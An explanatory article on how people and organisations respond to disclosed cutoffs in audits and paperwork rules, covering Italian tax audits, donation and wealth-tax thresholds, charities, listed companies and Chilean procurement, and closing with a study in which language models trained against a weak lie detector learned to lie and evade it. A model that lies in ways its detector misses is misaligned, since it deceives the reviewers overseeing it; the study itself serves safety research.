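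Separate evidence suggests that businesses report less when they feel protected from audits. Until 2005, small Italian businesses that kept more rigorous accounts faced a particularly low chance of an audit. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?*, found that after the government ended this arrangement, reported profits and turnover rose among the businesses most likely to have noticed the change.

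Although some businesses moved down toward the cutoff, average reports rose under the reward regime. Reported revenue was 2.4% higher in a sector's first year and 20.4% higher by its sixth. Reported costs rose almost as fast in percentage terms, but gross profits were 16.2% higher on average over the six years. Declared profit rose by a total of about €33,700 per business, or €5,600 a year. Average profit in the sample was about €42,000 in 2010.

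These effects are surprisingly large. The study found that reported revenue rose by 12% on average, but more than half of the businesses in the sample already met all of the regime's conditions in 2010, so they had no reason to report more. If those businesses had about the same revenue as the others, the others would have had to report about a quarter more revenue to produce that average.

The estimates for later years are also less reliable than those for the first few, because by 2015 every sector in the sample had joined and no untreated sectors remained for comparison. A second method, designed to avoid misleading comparisons between sectors that joined at different times, gave a similar pattern but covered only four years after the reform. The sample includes only businesses that filed every year from 2007 to 2016, which were larger and more compliant than the rest.

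Even if the gains are real, telling firms the revenue figure may not explain all of them. Businesses also had to bring their accounting indicators into range, and some may have declared more profit to do so.

### From the reform to the case against secrecy

Italy never kept the Sector Studies' revenue figures secret, so nobody can directly compare secret figures with disclosed ones. Di Gregorio and colleagues instead use the reform to work out what a secret rule would have achieved.

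Suppose that the authority in the numerical example above starts with a 9.1% chance of an audit for everyone, moves to 14% below the line and 5% above it, and then moves to 20% and 0%. Average declared revenue rises from €41,290 to €42,200 and then to €43,020. The first change adds about €220 for each percentage point of audit risk removed above the line, and the second adds about €165. The gains shrink because many firms raise their declared revenue to the line even when the gap in audit risk is small, which leaves fewer to do so as the gap widens.

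Someone who saw only the second change could therefore infer that the first had also raised revenue. If a concave curve, one that keeps flattening, is still rising later, it must have been rising earlier. Italy already had a gap before 2011, the reform widened it, and declared income rose. If the curve is concave, the original gap must have been better than no gap.

The proof that the curve is concave relies on two conditions, and the comparison with a flat rule that uses more audits needs a third.

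Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that the curve flattens when the gap is close to zero. They extend this result to larger gaps by assuming that the authority audits few small businesses, which keeps the gap from becoming very large. They don't specify in the proof how few businesses the authority must audit for this to hold.

**The distribution of true revenue has a suitable shape.** With f for the density of true revenue and e for the amount that a firm hides under a flat rule, the condition is

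f(ŷ + e) + e × f′(ŷ + e) > 0

If true revenues follow a bell curve centered on the predicted figure, this means firms hide less than one standard deviation. Di Gregorio and colleagues call this a very weak requirement. But the standard deviation is the typical error of the prediction, so the condition becomes harder to meet as the model gets more accurate. Evasion is also large in Italy, where self-employed people failed to pay 59.8% of the income tax they owed in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report* (2025).

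**The authority mostly removes audits instead of adding them.** Let α be the number of percentage points the authority adds to the audit rate below the line for each point it removes above the line. The theorem requires α to be less than 1/F − 1, where F is the share of firms with true revenue below ŷ + e, so that the disclosed rule uses fewer audits than the flat one. In the example, α is 1.2 and the limit is about 0.5, so the disclosed rule needs more audits, although it also collects more. Di Gregorio and colleagues think Italy met the condition because the reform's main purpose was to protect businesses that complied, but they don't check this against counts of audits on each side of the line.

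The result also depends on the model's assumption that, under a secret rule, taxpayers expect the same chance of an audit whatever they report. But taxpayers may well guess that low reports attract attention, even if they don't know the cutoff. The theorem therefore shows that a disclosed cutoff can beat random audits, but it is less informative about whether one can beat a secret scoring system like the one the American tax authority uses.

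In their 2022 version, Di Gregorio and Paradisi reached a similar conclusion by fitting a model of evasion to the clustering. They estimated that disclosure raised declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7%. This estimate doesn't depend on the concavity argument, but it too compares disclosure with a constant chance of an audit.

A theoretical paper, *A strategic analysis of the Italian audit mechanism*, argues that the Sector Studies made evasion worse by helping evaders coordinate. Each evader is safer when others evade too, and a published figure could show everyone in a trade how much to declare. The downward movement of reports towards that figure fits this view, but the rise in average reports doesn't, unless something other than the reform caused most of it.

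### What replaced the Sector Studies

Italy stopped using the Sector Studies after tax year 2017. The tax authority now gives each business a reliability score from 1 to 10, known as an ISA. The authority's guide, *Gli indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale* (2025), explains that the score combines several indicators and uses data from more than one year. Benefits begin at a score of 8 and increase in steps above it, so there is still a public cutoff, but it applies to the score instead of revenue.

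The share of businesses that qualify has risen. The finance ministry's *Analisi e statistiche sulle dichiarazioni fiscali 2019* reports that 34% of businesses met all the old conditions in 2017 and 39% scored at least 8 in 2018. For tax year 2024, *Gli Indici Sintetici di Affidabilità Fiscale*, by the Direzione Studi e Ricerche Economico-Fiscali, puts the share at 46.7% of about 2.7 million businesses.

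It is much less clear whether businesses became more honest. Total declared income was 24% higher in 2018 than in 2017, but a switch to cash accounting had made the 2017 figure unusually low. Businesses that scored at least 8 declared an average income of €91,000 in 2024, compared with €56,000 for all businesses. Since the score depends on what a business declares, that difference can't show that the rewards work. The official figures also don't include the number of businesses scoring just above 8, where clustering would appear.

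The score may also be becoming an audit trigger in the older sense. Sistema Ratio, an Italian tax publisher, reports that tax offices pick out businesses with scores below 8 and unusually low profits, then estimate their hidden revenue by applying the average markups of businesses with better records. The publisher argues that the law doesn't allow this use of the score.

In 2024, Italy added a scheme in which a business and the tax authority agree in advance on the business's taxable income for two years. The government expected the scheme to raise about €1.6 billion over the two years. Osservatorio CPI, a public finance research group in Milan, has asked how the government arrived at that estimate and how much the same businesses would have paid without the scheme.

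## Paperwork thresholds for donations and wealth

Italian businesses learned their revenue figure after the year had ended, so they could respond to it only on the tax return. Similar timing has helped researchers study thresholds that trigger paperwork instead of an audit. Many countries let people claim a deduction without proof up to a set amount and ask for a form or receipts above it. German commuters, for example, can claim up to €4,500 in travel costs without receipts. Larger claims save more tax but require paperwork above the threshold, so claims cluster at or just below it. Studies from the United States, Cyprus and France come closer than the audit studies to distinguishing false reports from real changes.

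### The $500 form in the United States

Americans who itemize their deductions can deduct the value of clothes, furniture and other goods they give to charity. Until tax year 1984, they had to attach a statement for any such gift, explaining what they gave, to whom, when, and how they valued it. From 1985, only people who claimed more than $500 had to provide these details, on Form 8283, and they didn't have to attach receipts. *Reducing evasion through self-reporting* (Tazhitdinova, 2018) uses this change to test whether a form can deter false claims even when it asks for no proof.

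After the change, claims bunched between $400 and $500 and became less common above $500. The distribution of claims for cash gifts, which the new rule didn't cover, stayed the same. The extra claims could have come from people who had given more than $500 but wanted to avoid the form, had never bothered to write a statement about small gifts, or made gifts up. A working version of the study, Tazhitdinova (2017), *Reducing Evasion Through Self-Reporting*, separates these groups in three steps.

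1. Measure how much people dislike the form. Anyone who claimed more than $500 had to give much the same details before and after the change, so it gave them no new chance to cheat. If fewer people claim $600 than before, the missing ones are presumably avoiding the form. At a tax rate of 30%, claiming $500 instead of $600 costs $30, so these people would rather lose $30 than fill it in. Tazhitdinova takes them out of the pile-up and puts them back above the line.

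2. Estimate how many true gifts the old rule kept off tax returns. In 1984, someone with a $50 gift had to write a statement or lose a $50 deduction. In 1985, someone with a $550 gift faced the same choice. If 40% of people with $550 gifts gave up the $50, then 40% of people with $50 gifts probably did so in 1984, and every 60 claims in the 1984 data stand for 100 gifts.

3. Count the rest of the increase as false.

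By this method, false claims made up 21% of the value of the added donations in 1985 and 48% in 1986. The published article concludes that about half of the new donations were due to evasion.

The second step predicts far more small claims than people made after the change, probably because many people don't bother to claim small gifts even when no paperwork is required. When Tazhitdinova scales the prediction down to match the observed total, the false share rises to between 61% and 65%. But the third step could overstate cheating because it counts any unexplained increase as false. If charities responded to the simpler rule by asking for more donated goods, the false share would include some real gifts.

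Tazhitdinova thinks most people learned about the new rule in early 1986, while preparing their 1985 returns. By then they could no longer change what they had given in 1985, so most of that year's response must have been a change in reporting. A reporting response can be honest, as when someone who gives away old clothes every year starts to claim them, and by the 21% estimate, most of the added donations were real.

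The published article estimates that the simpler rule saved people $55 each in reporting costs. The 2017 version put the saving at $82 in 2015 prices. Both figures seem high for a form that probably takes less than an hour, though they may include a fear that filing it attracts an audit. They also depend on whether people who came down to $500 gave less or only reported less, which tax returns don't show. If they gave as much as before, they lost the whole tax saving on the unreported part, which implies that they strongly disliked the form. The 2017 version puts the form's average cost at $90 to $99 in mid-1980s prices under this assumption. If they gave less, they kept the goods, and the estimate falls to $40 to $51.

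There is a better case for a paperwork threshold than for audit triggers that flag high figures, which the theory of audit cutoffs did little to justify. Requiring a form for every gift burdens honest people who give small amounts, while never requiring one makes cheating easy. Suppose nobody thinks it worth cheating to save less than $60 in tax. At a tax rate of 30%, a threshold of $200 would then spare small givers the form without tempting anyone to lie. Real people vary more than this. Tazhitdinova's 2017 calibration puts the best threshold at about $350, which would cut the combined loss from paperwork and evasion by an estimated 70% compared with the $500 threshold.

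### Receipts in Cyprus

Cyprus requires stronger evidence than the American form does. People who claim more than a set amount in donations must attach receipts from the charity. Clifford and Mavrokonstantis (2019) used tax records from 1999 to 2010 to study the effect of this rule in *Tax Enforcement Using a Hybrid Between Self- and Third-Party Reporting*.

Before 2003, the amount that people could claim without receipts depended on their salary. The limit rose from 60 to 100 Cyprus pounds (£) at a salary of £7,500, and from £100 to £150 at a salary of £10,000. Average claims jumped by about £30 at the lower salary and £35 at the higher one, or roughly £0.70 for every £1 increase in the limit. Jumps of this size would occur if seven in ten people moved from claiming the old limit to claiming the new one and the rest did not change their claims.

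This is a regression discontinuity design, which bunching usually undermines. The design works here because the cutoffs apply to salaries, while people respond by changing the donations they claim. Few people could set their salary at exactly £10,000, and hardly anyone would do so just to claim another £50 without receipts. Salaries did cluster at round numbers, but once Clifford and Mavrokonstantis removed salaries that were multiples of £500, no cluster remained at either cutoff.

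The jump in claims doesn't show whether people gave more, but a later change in the limit helps to answer that. From 2003, the limit was £150 for everyone. Cyprus then adopted the euro, and the tax form for 2008 set the limit at €300, or about £175. The tax authority published the form only after the end of 2008, so anyone who responded to the new limit could change what they claimed but not what they had given that year.

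Suppose Anna and Nikos both claimed £150 in 2007. Anna had given exactly £150, adding to her usual gifts to reach the limit. Nikos had given £20 and claimed as much as he could without receipts. Both gave the same amounts in 2008. When the new form came out, Nikos raised his claim to £175. Anna had given £150, so if she was honest, she claimed £150 again. The share of the old cluster that moves to the new limit in the first year therefore measures how many people adjust their claims without changing their gifts.

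Clifford and Mavrokonstantis followed people who filed every year from 2003 to 2010 and calculated

L = B₁₇₅(2008) / B₁₅₀(2007) = 0.64,

where B is the excess number of people at each limit. At least 64% of the response was therefore a change in reporting alone. The true share could be higher, because some people like Nikos may not have noticed the new limit at first. The cluster at £175 kept growing in 2009 and 2010, but by then people had also had time to change what they gave.

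Multiplying £0.7 by 64% gives at least £0.45 of pure reporting for every extra £1 allowed without receipts. This assumes the two estimates can be combined, although the £0.7 describes people with salaries near two cutoffs around 2000 and the 64% describes a broader group in 2008.

The test would fail if people had known about the new limit in time to give more. Clifford and Mavrokonstantis think this is very unlikely. The government had told people to convert prices at the official exchange rate, which would have put the limit at about €250, not €300. Most people also file in the last week before the April deadline, so few would have looked for the form months early. In 2007, there was no cluster at £175.

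But people could have changed what they reported without lying. Someone who gave £200 and lost the receipts might have claimed £150 in 2007 and £175 in 2008, both less than they gave. The late announcement rules out new gifts as an explanation, but it doesn't show how much people had already given.

The limit also made people less responsive to the tax subsidy for giving. Among bank employees from 2003 to 2007, 38% of those at the limit changed their claim the following year, compared with 79% of the others. Employees who never claimed exactly the limit responded clearly when tax rates changed the cost of giving. Those who claimed exactly the limit at least once responded much less, and their response could have been due to chance. That makes sense if many of them were not giving the amount they claimed.

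### Simpler wealth tax returns in France

France taxed household wealth until 2017. From 2011, the tax applied to households with more than €1.3 million. Households valued their own assets, and no bank or other third party reported those values to the tax authority. Until 2011, every household that owed the tax had to list its properties, financial assets and debts in detail. A reform in June 2011 let households with less than €3 million report little more than their total gross and net wealth, though they still had to give the details if the authority asked. In 2013, the government lowered this limit to €2.57 million.

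In *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities*, Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2026) studied the change using the wealth and income tax returns of all households that owed the tax. Households clustered just below €3 million in 2011. In 2013, that cluster disappeared and one formed below €2.57 million, where there had been none the year before.

The timing of the 2011 reform allows the same kind of test as in Cyprus. The tax that year was on wealth held on January 1, so by June households could no longer change the wealth being taxed. Those that moved below €3 million to use the short return must have valued their assets lower or left some out. The cluster was larger in 2012, possibly because many households had already filed their 2011 returns when the government announced the reform. The 2013 change can't be used for this test because the government passed it in July 2012, which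 gave households months to rearrange their wealth.

To measure the response to the 2013 change, Garbinti and colleagues looked at growth in reported wealth. A household with €2.50 million in 2012 would reach the new limit if its wealth grew by 2.8%. If it reported €2.56 million in 2013, its growth was 0.4 percentage points short of the limit. The general formula is

g = (W₂₀₁₃ − €2.57 million) / W₂₀₁₂,

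where W is reported wealth. A household with a g just below zero has stopped just short of the limit.

The comparison group consists of slightly richer households, with €2.71 million to €2.78 million in 2012. They were too far above the new limit to come down to it easily, and not close enough to the old one to have responded to it. Garbinti and colleagues gave them an imaginary limit at the same relative distance and calculated g in the same way. If nobody had responded to the real limit, g should have had the same distribution in both groups, as it did for similar groups in earlier years. The counterfactual comes from real households instead of a fitted curve, which avoids the main problem that Blomquist and colleagues found with bunching estimates. But the method assumes that the wealth of both groups would otherwise have grown at similar rates.

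About 14% of households that started just below the limit held their reported wealth down to stay there. Their reported growth was 3.3 points lower than expected, which meant they reported almost no growth. Across all households that started below the limit, growth was about 0.5 points lower on average, a reduction of roughly 20% from the normal rate. Only 3.2% of households that started above the limit moved below it, perhaps because reporting a fall in wealth might attract attention. When households that started above the limit are included, the average reduction was 0.28 points, or about 15%.

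In 2013, households in the cluster left out an average of €124,000 each. By 2017, the average had grown to €271,000, almost 10% of their wealth, which saved them €2,435 a year in tax. The cluster at the old €3 million limit disappeared as soon as the limit moved, but households that had been below it were still reporting less wealth than expected in 2017. They had stopped bunching without correcting their earlier reports, so a histogram would have wrongly suggested that the underreporting had ended.

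### Were French households hiding wealth?

Garbinti and colleagues think evasion is the main explanation, based on indirect evidence. Households that reported slower growth in wealth did not show the matching fall in income that might have occurred if they had really saved less, although the researchers acknowledge that their data could have missed a modest fall. Households in the cluster held more of their wealth in housing, which is hard to value, and less in financial assets. Those with assets that are easy to sell did not respond most, though they should have if households were really reducing their wealth. Also, households tended to leave the cluster after a large rise in their financial assets, which are harder to understate than a house.

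The last digits of the reported totals also followed unusual patterns just below the limit, while on detailed returns they were close to random. The patterns could come from made-up figures, but a household that has to report only a total may also round it. A low valuation isn't always evasion either, since the owner of a Paris apartment can often choose from a range of reasonable prices.

Some households may have wanted to avoid the long return or keep their affairs private, but Garbinti and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because households had to keep the records anyway and the government already had much of the information. They also looked at the €1.3 million line, below which households owed no wealth tax. If many households had been staying below that line to avoid the long return, some should have moved above it once they could file the short one. But about 41% of the households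 expected just above the line were missing in 2017, compared with 40% above the equivalent line in 2010.

They add that the €2,435 saving is about 2% of the average household's taxable income, more than people in other studies would pay to avoid tax paperwork. That is weaker evidence, because French households that stayed below the limit saved tax as well as avoiding the long return. Their tax saving therefore doesn't show how much they minded the paperwork, unlike the tax saving that Americans gave up when they stopped at $500 to avoid a form.

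Garbinti and colleagues also estimate that the response to the disclosure limit was ten times as large as the response to higher tax rates. But the tax incentives were small. In 2010, for example, the rate rose from 0.55% to 0.75% on wealth above €1.3 million, so the higher rate added €200 to the tax bill of a household €100,000 over that threshold.

The field studies each leave a different question open.

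| Study | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Tazhitdinova | False claims from true gifts that people had not bothered to claim | Smaller gifts from smaller claims, among people who came down to $500 |
| Clifford and Mavrokonstantis | Changes in claims from changes in giving | False claims from true gifts without receipts |
| Garbinti and colleagues | The effect of the disclosure limit from normal growth in wealth | Hidden assets from low but reasonable valuations |

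### Observing both work and reports

None of these researchers knew what people had really given or owned. In *Tax Notches in the Lab*, Bernasconi, Buso and colleagues (2025) had 510 students in Venice earn money in a laboratory, so the researchers could see both what each student earned and what the student reported. Students had two minutes per round to move sliders on a screen, and earned €1 for each one they moved to the middle of its bar.

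One group of students paid a flat tax of 40%. Another paid 10% of their reported income if it was €10 or less, and 40% of all of it if it was more. Under this second rule, an honest student kept €9 after completing 10 sliders but only €6.60 after completing 11, and had to complete 15 to get back to €9. In half of the sessions, students could also report less than they had earned, with a 10% chance of an audit and a fine of twice the unpaid tax.

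When students couldn't cheat, they stopped at exactly 10 sliders in about 24% of rounds. When they could, this fell to about 10%, but about 24% of reports were still exactly €10. Of the extra reports at €10 compared with the flat tax, 43% came from students who had earned €10 and reported it honestly, and 57% came from students who had earned more.

The data suggest that students in the second group raised false reports to €10 rather than lowering higher ones. Reports above €10 were about as common as under the flat tax, while far fewer students earned more than €10 and reported less than €10. Bernasconi and colleagues conclude that the change in evasion came mainly from these raised reports, and the change in effort mainly from students who would otherwise have earned more than €10 and did less work. On average, students hid 39% of their income under the two-rate tax and 49% under the flat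 tax. Each student faced only one tax system, so these shifts are inferred from group averages.

More honest reports didn't always bring in more tax. A student who earned €16 and reported €6 under the flat tax paid €2.40. A student with the same earnings who reported €10 under the two-rate system hid €4 less but paid only €1.

The experiment changed the tax rate at the line, not the paperwork, which probably explains why reports below it rose. Hiding another euro below €10 saved only 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under the flat tax, so students had less reason to hide it. A limit on claims without receipts doesn't reduce the gain from lying, because someone who invents a donation saves as much tax on the last pound below the limit as on the first.

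## Regulatory triggers for charities, listed companies and public buyers

Organizations often have less control over the figures regulators use than taxpayers have over the donations they report on a tax return. A US charity can keep its yearly income under a limit by postponing a fundraising drive, and charities cluster just below their limit. A listed company can influence the market value of its shares but can't set it, and listed companies cluster more loosely. Public bodies in Chile didn't know about the score that helped decide which of them would be audited, and there is no sign that they clustered. But Chilean officials still reduced their exposure to auditors by changing how they bought goods and services.

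### Charities that cut income or stopped filing

Most US charities must file a public return every year. Until 2008, charities with receipts of up to $100,000 and assets of up to $250,000 could use a short form. Larger ones had to file a longer form with a detailed breakdown of their spending. The IRS estimated that the short form took 164 hours a year and the long one 260, mainly because the long form required more bookkeeping. Since charities pay no income tax on their receipts, their only obvious reason to understate them is to stay below a threshold like this one.

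Marx (2018), in *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information*, used returns from 1990 to 2010 to study the $100,000 line and those that replaced it. Standard bunching estimates imply that the average charity near the line cut its reported income by $750 to $1,000. That average includes the great majority of charities, which made no cut, while those that did so to stay below the line cut their receipts by about $4,500 each. More than half of the charities just below $100,000 filed the long form anyway, because they had too many assets or by choice, so the line gave them no reason to keep their receipts down.

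Marx then followed the same charities from year to year and found that many more disappeared from the data than cut their income. The table shows what happened to charities that were expected to grow past the threshold. Its count of missing charities excludes those that would normally drop out of the data.

| Out of every 1,000 charities | $100,000 line, 1991–2007 | $200,000 line, 2010–2011 |
|---|---|---|
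| Cut reported income and stayed below | 26 | 48 |
| Went missing instead of landing just above | 80 | 36 |
| Went missing instead of landing further above | 93 | 1 |

A single year's distribution is misleading here because even a charity that grows from $90,000 to $200,000 may drop out of the data, which lowers the counts throughout the range above the line. The fitted curve then runs too low near the line, so the method finds too many extra charities below it and too few missing above it. Using panel data reduces the estimated average cut at the $100,000 line from $753 to $405. At the $200,000 line the estimate is $934, perhaps because the long form had become more demanding by then.

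In the snapshot, the shortage above the line is about one and a half times the excess below it, which hints at the problem but doesn't show whether the missing charities closed, merged or filed late. Marx found that charities just below $100,000 were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to go missing the following year, but not clearly more likely to disappear permanently. Those that went missing because of the line were absent for about a year and a half on average. Most of them probably filed late or skipped a year while they organized their accounts.

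Marx used a rule change to test whether charities really cut their income to stay below a threshold. The threshold was $1 million for 2008, $500,000 for 2009 and $200,000 from 2010, so charities had a reason to stay just below $500,000 only in 2009. That year, charities near the threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to exceed it than expected. If they had left income off their returns, they would have had no reason to do so again in 2010. If they had moved donations from December to January, their 2010 income would have been higher than usual. Instead, they were still about two percentage points less likely to be above $500,000 in each of the next three years.

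Marx concludes that some charities gave up income and never fully made up for it. A charity that contacts fewer donors one year may also receive less the next. The estimates of average income after 2009 are too imprecise to show how much money these charities lost, and the two-point effect doesn't rule out misreporting or retiming by others. There is some evidence of retiming at the old $100,000 line. Among charities that eventually grew past it, those with paid administrative staff were about five points more likely to hold back when they first approached it. Staff may make it easier to shift income between years, though charities that eventually cross the line may not be typical.

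Most of the burden seems to come from filing the long form for the first time. Only about 5 in 1,000 charities already above the $100,000 line cut their income to get below it. Nearly 80% of charities whose receipts fell below the line in 2007 kept filing the long form.

The panel results also strengthen the case for lowering the threshold. By the standard estimate, lowering it would be worthwhile only if each additional long form were worth at least $753 to the public. Marx puts the figure at about $54 for the old threshold, mainly because charities that stay below the threshold one year are more likely to do so again. Raising the threshold therefore loses more reports than a single year's data suggest.

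### Listed companies and the $75 million line

The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report on their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate, and to have an outside auditor vouch for those controls. From November 2004, these rules applied to companies with a public float of $75 million or more. The public float is the market value, at the end of the company's second fiscal quarter, of the shares not held by managers and controlling owners. Smaller companies received repeated extensions, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's report. They also had more time to file their accounts.

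*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) compares the floats that companies reported in 2003–2007 with those from 1994–2002, before the $75 million line existed. The earlier distribution, used as the counterfactual, was smooth at $75 million, while the later one had an excess of companies below the line and a sharp drop above it.

Suppose outsiders hold 8 million shares of a company at $10 each, for a float of $80 million. The company borrows $6 million and buys back 600,000 shares, which lowers its float to $74 million. Its staff, factories and sales stay the same. If the share price then rises to $10.20, the float is about $75.5 million, back above the $75 million threshold. A cautious company would therefore aim well below $75 million, and would still not know exactly what its float would be.

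This uncertainty spreads the cluster out, so Ewens and colleagues did not look for a spike. They compared the number of companies at or below each float with the number expected, and measured the area A between the two curves. If f is the expected number of companies per $1 million of float, the width of the band that moves is

Δ = √(2A / f).

For example, suppose there are 10 companies for every $1 million of float, and all those between $75 million and $95 million move down to $75 million. These 200 companies cut their floats by $10 million on average, so A is 2,000 and Δ is √(4,000 / 10) = 20, or $20 million. Random price changes roughly cancel out because some companies end up above their target and others below it. But if all 200 companies aim for $70 million to be safe, A rises to 3,000 and Δ to about 24.5. The method then overestimates how far above $75 million the companies started.

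The actual estimate is close to the first figure in this example. A company with a float of about $95 million would have found it barely worthwhile to get below the threshold.

Companies seem to have lowered their floats mainly by paying more to shareholders, through dividends and share buybacks, and borrowing to replace the money. After the rule took effect, debt and payouts rose at companies just below the line relative to those just above it. Companies below the line did not clearly invest less or place more of their shares with insiders. The response was therefore real, but it changed companies' financing rather than what they produced.

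Some companies may also have timed bad news to lower their share price. Ewens and colleagues found that companies below the regulatory lines were more likely to release bad news in the second quarter, when the float is measured, but not in the third. Bad news pushes companies below a line even when no rule applies, so the researchers compared this pattern with years without the rule. This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison is still mostly between different companies, not the same company over time.

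To estimate what the rules cost companies, Ewens and colleagues calculated the cost of the extra debt. A company that cut its float from $95 million to $75 million would raise its debt by about 11 percentage points as a share of its value. Earlier research on the costs of too much debt implies that this would cost the company about $122,000 a year, so the rules must have cost it about as much. In a survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of about $510,000. Companies may exaggerate their costs in such surveys to win looser rules. The bunching estimate is also lower because it subtracts any benefits of the rules, such as cheaper capital for companies with more reliable accounts.

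The $122,000 figure assumes that companies used debt to get below the $75 million threshold; using well-timed bad news would have had a different cost. The estimated cost of using debt also rises with the square of the cut, so mistaking a $20 million band for a $24.5 million one would raise it by more than 40%. The estimate covers everything that changed at the threshold, including the earlier filing deadlines, so it can't isolate the cost of the auditor's report.

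Ewens and colleagues found similar clusters at two other thresholds, $25 million and $700 million, each with its own exemptions. In the published version of the study (2024), they estimated that the rules at each threshold cost companies near it 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. Ewens told Columbia Business School that companies are unlikely to hold down their float indefinitely because they want to grow.

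The SEC may soon replace these thresholds. A company's filer status now depends on its revenue as well as its float (Proskauer, *SEC Proposes Significant Overhaul of Filer Status Framework*). In May 2026, the SEC proposed requiring the auditor's report only from companies whose float has exceeded $2 billion for two years in a row (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). It would calculate the float from the average share price over the last ten trading days of the second quarter (*More Big News*, 2026).

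Averaging would make it harder for a company to get below the line through one bad day on the stock market. But the two-year rule could make avoidance easier, since a company near the line might need to get below it only every other year. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that the proposal would make limited disclosure and no auditor's report the default for about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed. A new cluster near $2 billion would involve far fewer companies than the old one, but each would be much larger.

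### Public buyers in Chile

Chile's national auditor, the Comptroller, checks whether hospitals, ministries and other public bodies follow the rules when they buy goods and services. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) studies how audits in 2011 and 2012 affected what these bodies did next.

The Comptroller first sorted public bodies by the risk that they would break the rules. For the 59% with medium risk, it calculated an "importance score" from their budgets, assets, debts, staff numbers, payments to the private sector and sector-specific measures such as a hospital's complexity. Each of the Comptroller's internal units then divided the range of scores among its bodies into three equal parts. If the scores ran from 10 to 70, for example, the cutoffs would be 30 and 50. Other factors also mattered, but bodies just above the main cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage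 points more likely to be audited than those just below it.

It would have been very hard for a body to keep its score just below a cutoff. Only a small team at the Comptroller knew about the scores, and it changed the weights every year. The cutoffs also depended on other bodies' scores. If the top score in the example had been 85 instead of 70, the cutoffs would have been 35 and 60. Even a body that knew all this would have had to change its staff, assets or budget to modestly reduce its chance of an audit. Bodies therefore lacked two of the conditions for clustering, knowledge of the cutoff and precise control of their scores.

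Gerardino and colleagues tested for a break in the distribution of scores at the cutoff and found no statistically significant one. The estimated log difference in the distribution's height from just below the cutoff to just above it was −0.1, with a standard error of 0.2. That is about 10% fewer bodies just above the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% fewer to 34% more. The test could easily have missed a modest cluster, so the secrecy of the score is stronger evidence that nobody was aiming for the cutoff.

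Because public bodies had not chosen which side of the cutoff they were on, Gerardino and colleagues could use regression discontinuity to study the effects of the audits. Bodies just above the cutoff spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their purchasing money through auctions than those just below it, and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. Any qualified firm can bid in an auction, while officials choose the supplier for a direct contract, often after a single quote. The government had been promoting auctions, and the Comptroller's leaders had expected audits to encourage them.

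Only some of the bodies above the cutoff faced an audit because of their score, so the effect on each of them must have been larger than the average change above the cutoff. Dividing the change in auctions by the jump in the audit rate gives an effect of 38 to 49 points. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Gerardino and colleagues caution that the figure is very imprecise, and it seems too large to take literally, given that auctions normally made up about 64% of spending.

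Officials justified more than half of the additional direct contracts as emergencies, the easiest justification to abuse. The bodies gave fewer contracts to large firms, to firms from other regions and to firms that had not sold to them before, though they did not change what they bought or how much they spent. Prices rose by an estimated 10% to 15% for some standard products. The price estimate is weaker evidence because most purchases had no comparable unit price and it covers only products that had shifted strongly between procedures.

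To find out why officials avoided auctions, the researchers arranged for the Comptroller to run extra audits in 2015 and record every check on 105 contracts.

| | Direct contracts | Auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found per contract | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | 9.3 | 7.7 |

The first two rows use the raw averages in the study's online appendix (2022), and the last row follows from them. Officials made no more mistakes per check in auctions, but auctions have more steps, and the Comptroller's checklist covered most of them. About 90% of the additional checks concerned how officials had awarded the contract, where the two procedures differ most. After adjusting for the type and size of purchase, Gerardino and colleagues also found that auctions were about twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation.

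An official can learn from an audit that auctions are riskier. In a survey of 213 purchasing officials, 73% considered the consequences of infractions found in an audit at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. Few expected formal penalties, but many worried about their careers and their reputation at work. The survey also makes two other explanations unlikely. Audits took officials a median of five hours, too little to cause many real emergencies, and hardly any officials thought a body was safer from auditors in the year after an audit. The chance of another audit did not in fact fall.

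The effect was about half as large the following year and was no longer clearly different from zero. By then, the Comptroller had audited many of the bodies that had been below the cutoff, and others had probably heard about the checklist. In the survey, 80% of officials said they learned about audits from people at other public bodies. If the comparison group had also begun to avoid auctions, the gap between the groups would shrink even though more bodies were avoiding them.

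Because the score was secret, officials couldn't control whether they were audited, but they could still choose direct contracts, which gave auditors fewer steps to check than auctions did. The study doesn't show that secrecy caused this shift, because it had no comparison with a public cutoff. If officials had known how the score worked, they might have avoided both the cutoff and the auctions. A density test would miss the shift in either case, because choosing direct contracts doesn't change the score.

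Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors could check a random sample of the steps in each auction, so that auctions and direct contracts involve the same number of checks. They could look more closely at the reasons officials give for direct contracts, especially emergencies, or make more frequent visits to bodies that use them heavily. The Comptroller could also reduce the penalties for minor mistakes in auctions. Checking fewer steps would reduce the incentive to avoid auctions, but auditors would miss some of the mistakes they now find.

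## Language models trained with a lie detector that has a cutoff

After an audit, Chilean officials moved spending toward contracts that involved fewer checks. Similarly, a language model trained with a lie detector can shift toward the kinds of lie that the detector is worse at catching. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a rule much like an audit trigger. Answers that scored above a cutoff went to a reviewer who could recognize lies, and the rest went to one who couldn't. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, one common training method produced models that lied in most of their answers and almost always got past the detector. With a better detector, the same method produced mostly honest models.

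### A detector and two reviewers

In preference learning, reviewers compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind that reviewers prefer. A reviewer who can't tell that an answer is false may well prefer it, since a false answer can report success where an honest one has to admit failure. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the study, Cundy (2025) said that a detailed check of a single AI coding session could cost thousands of dollars. A developer would therefore like to save careful reviewers for answers that are probably false.

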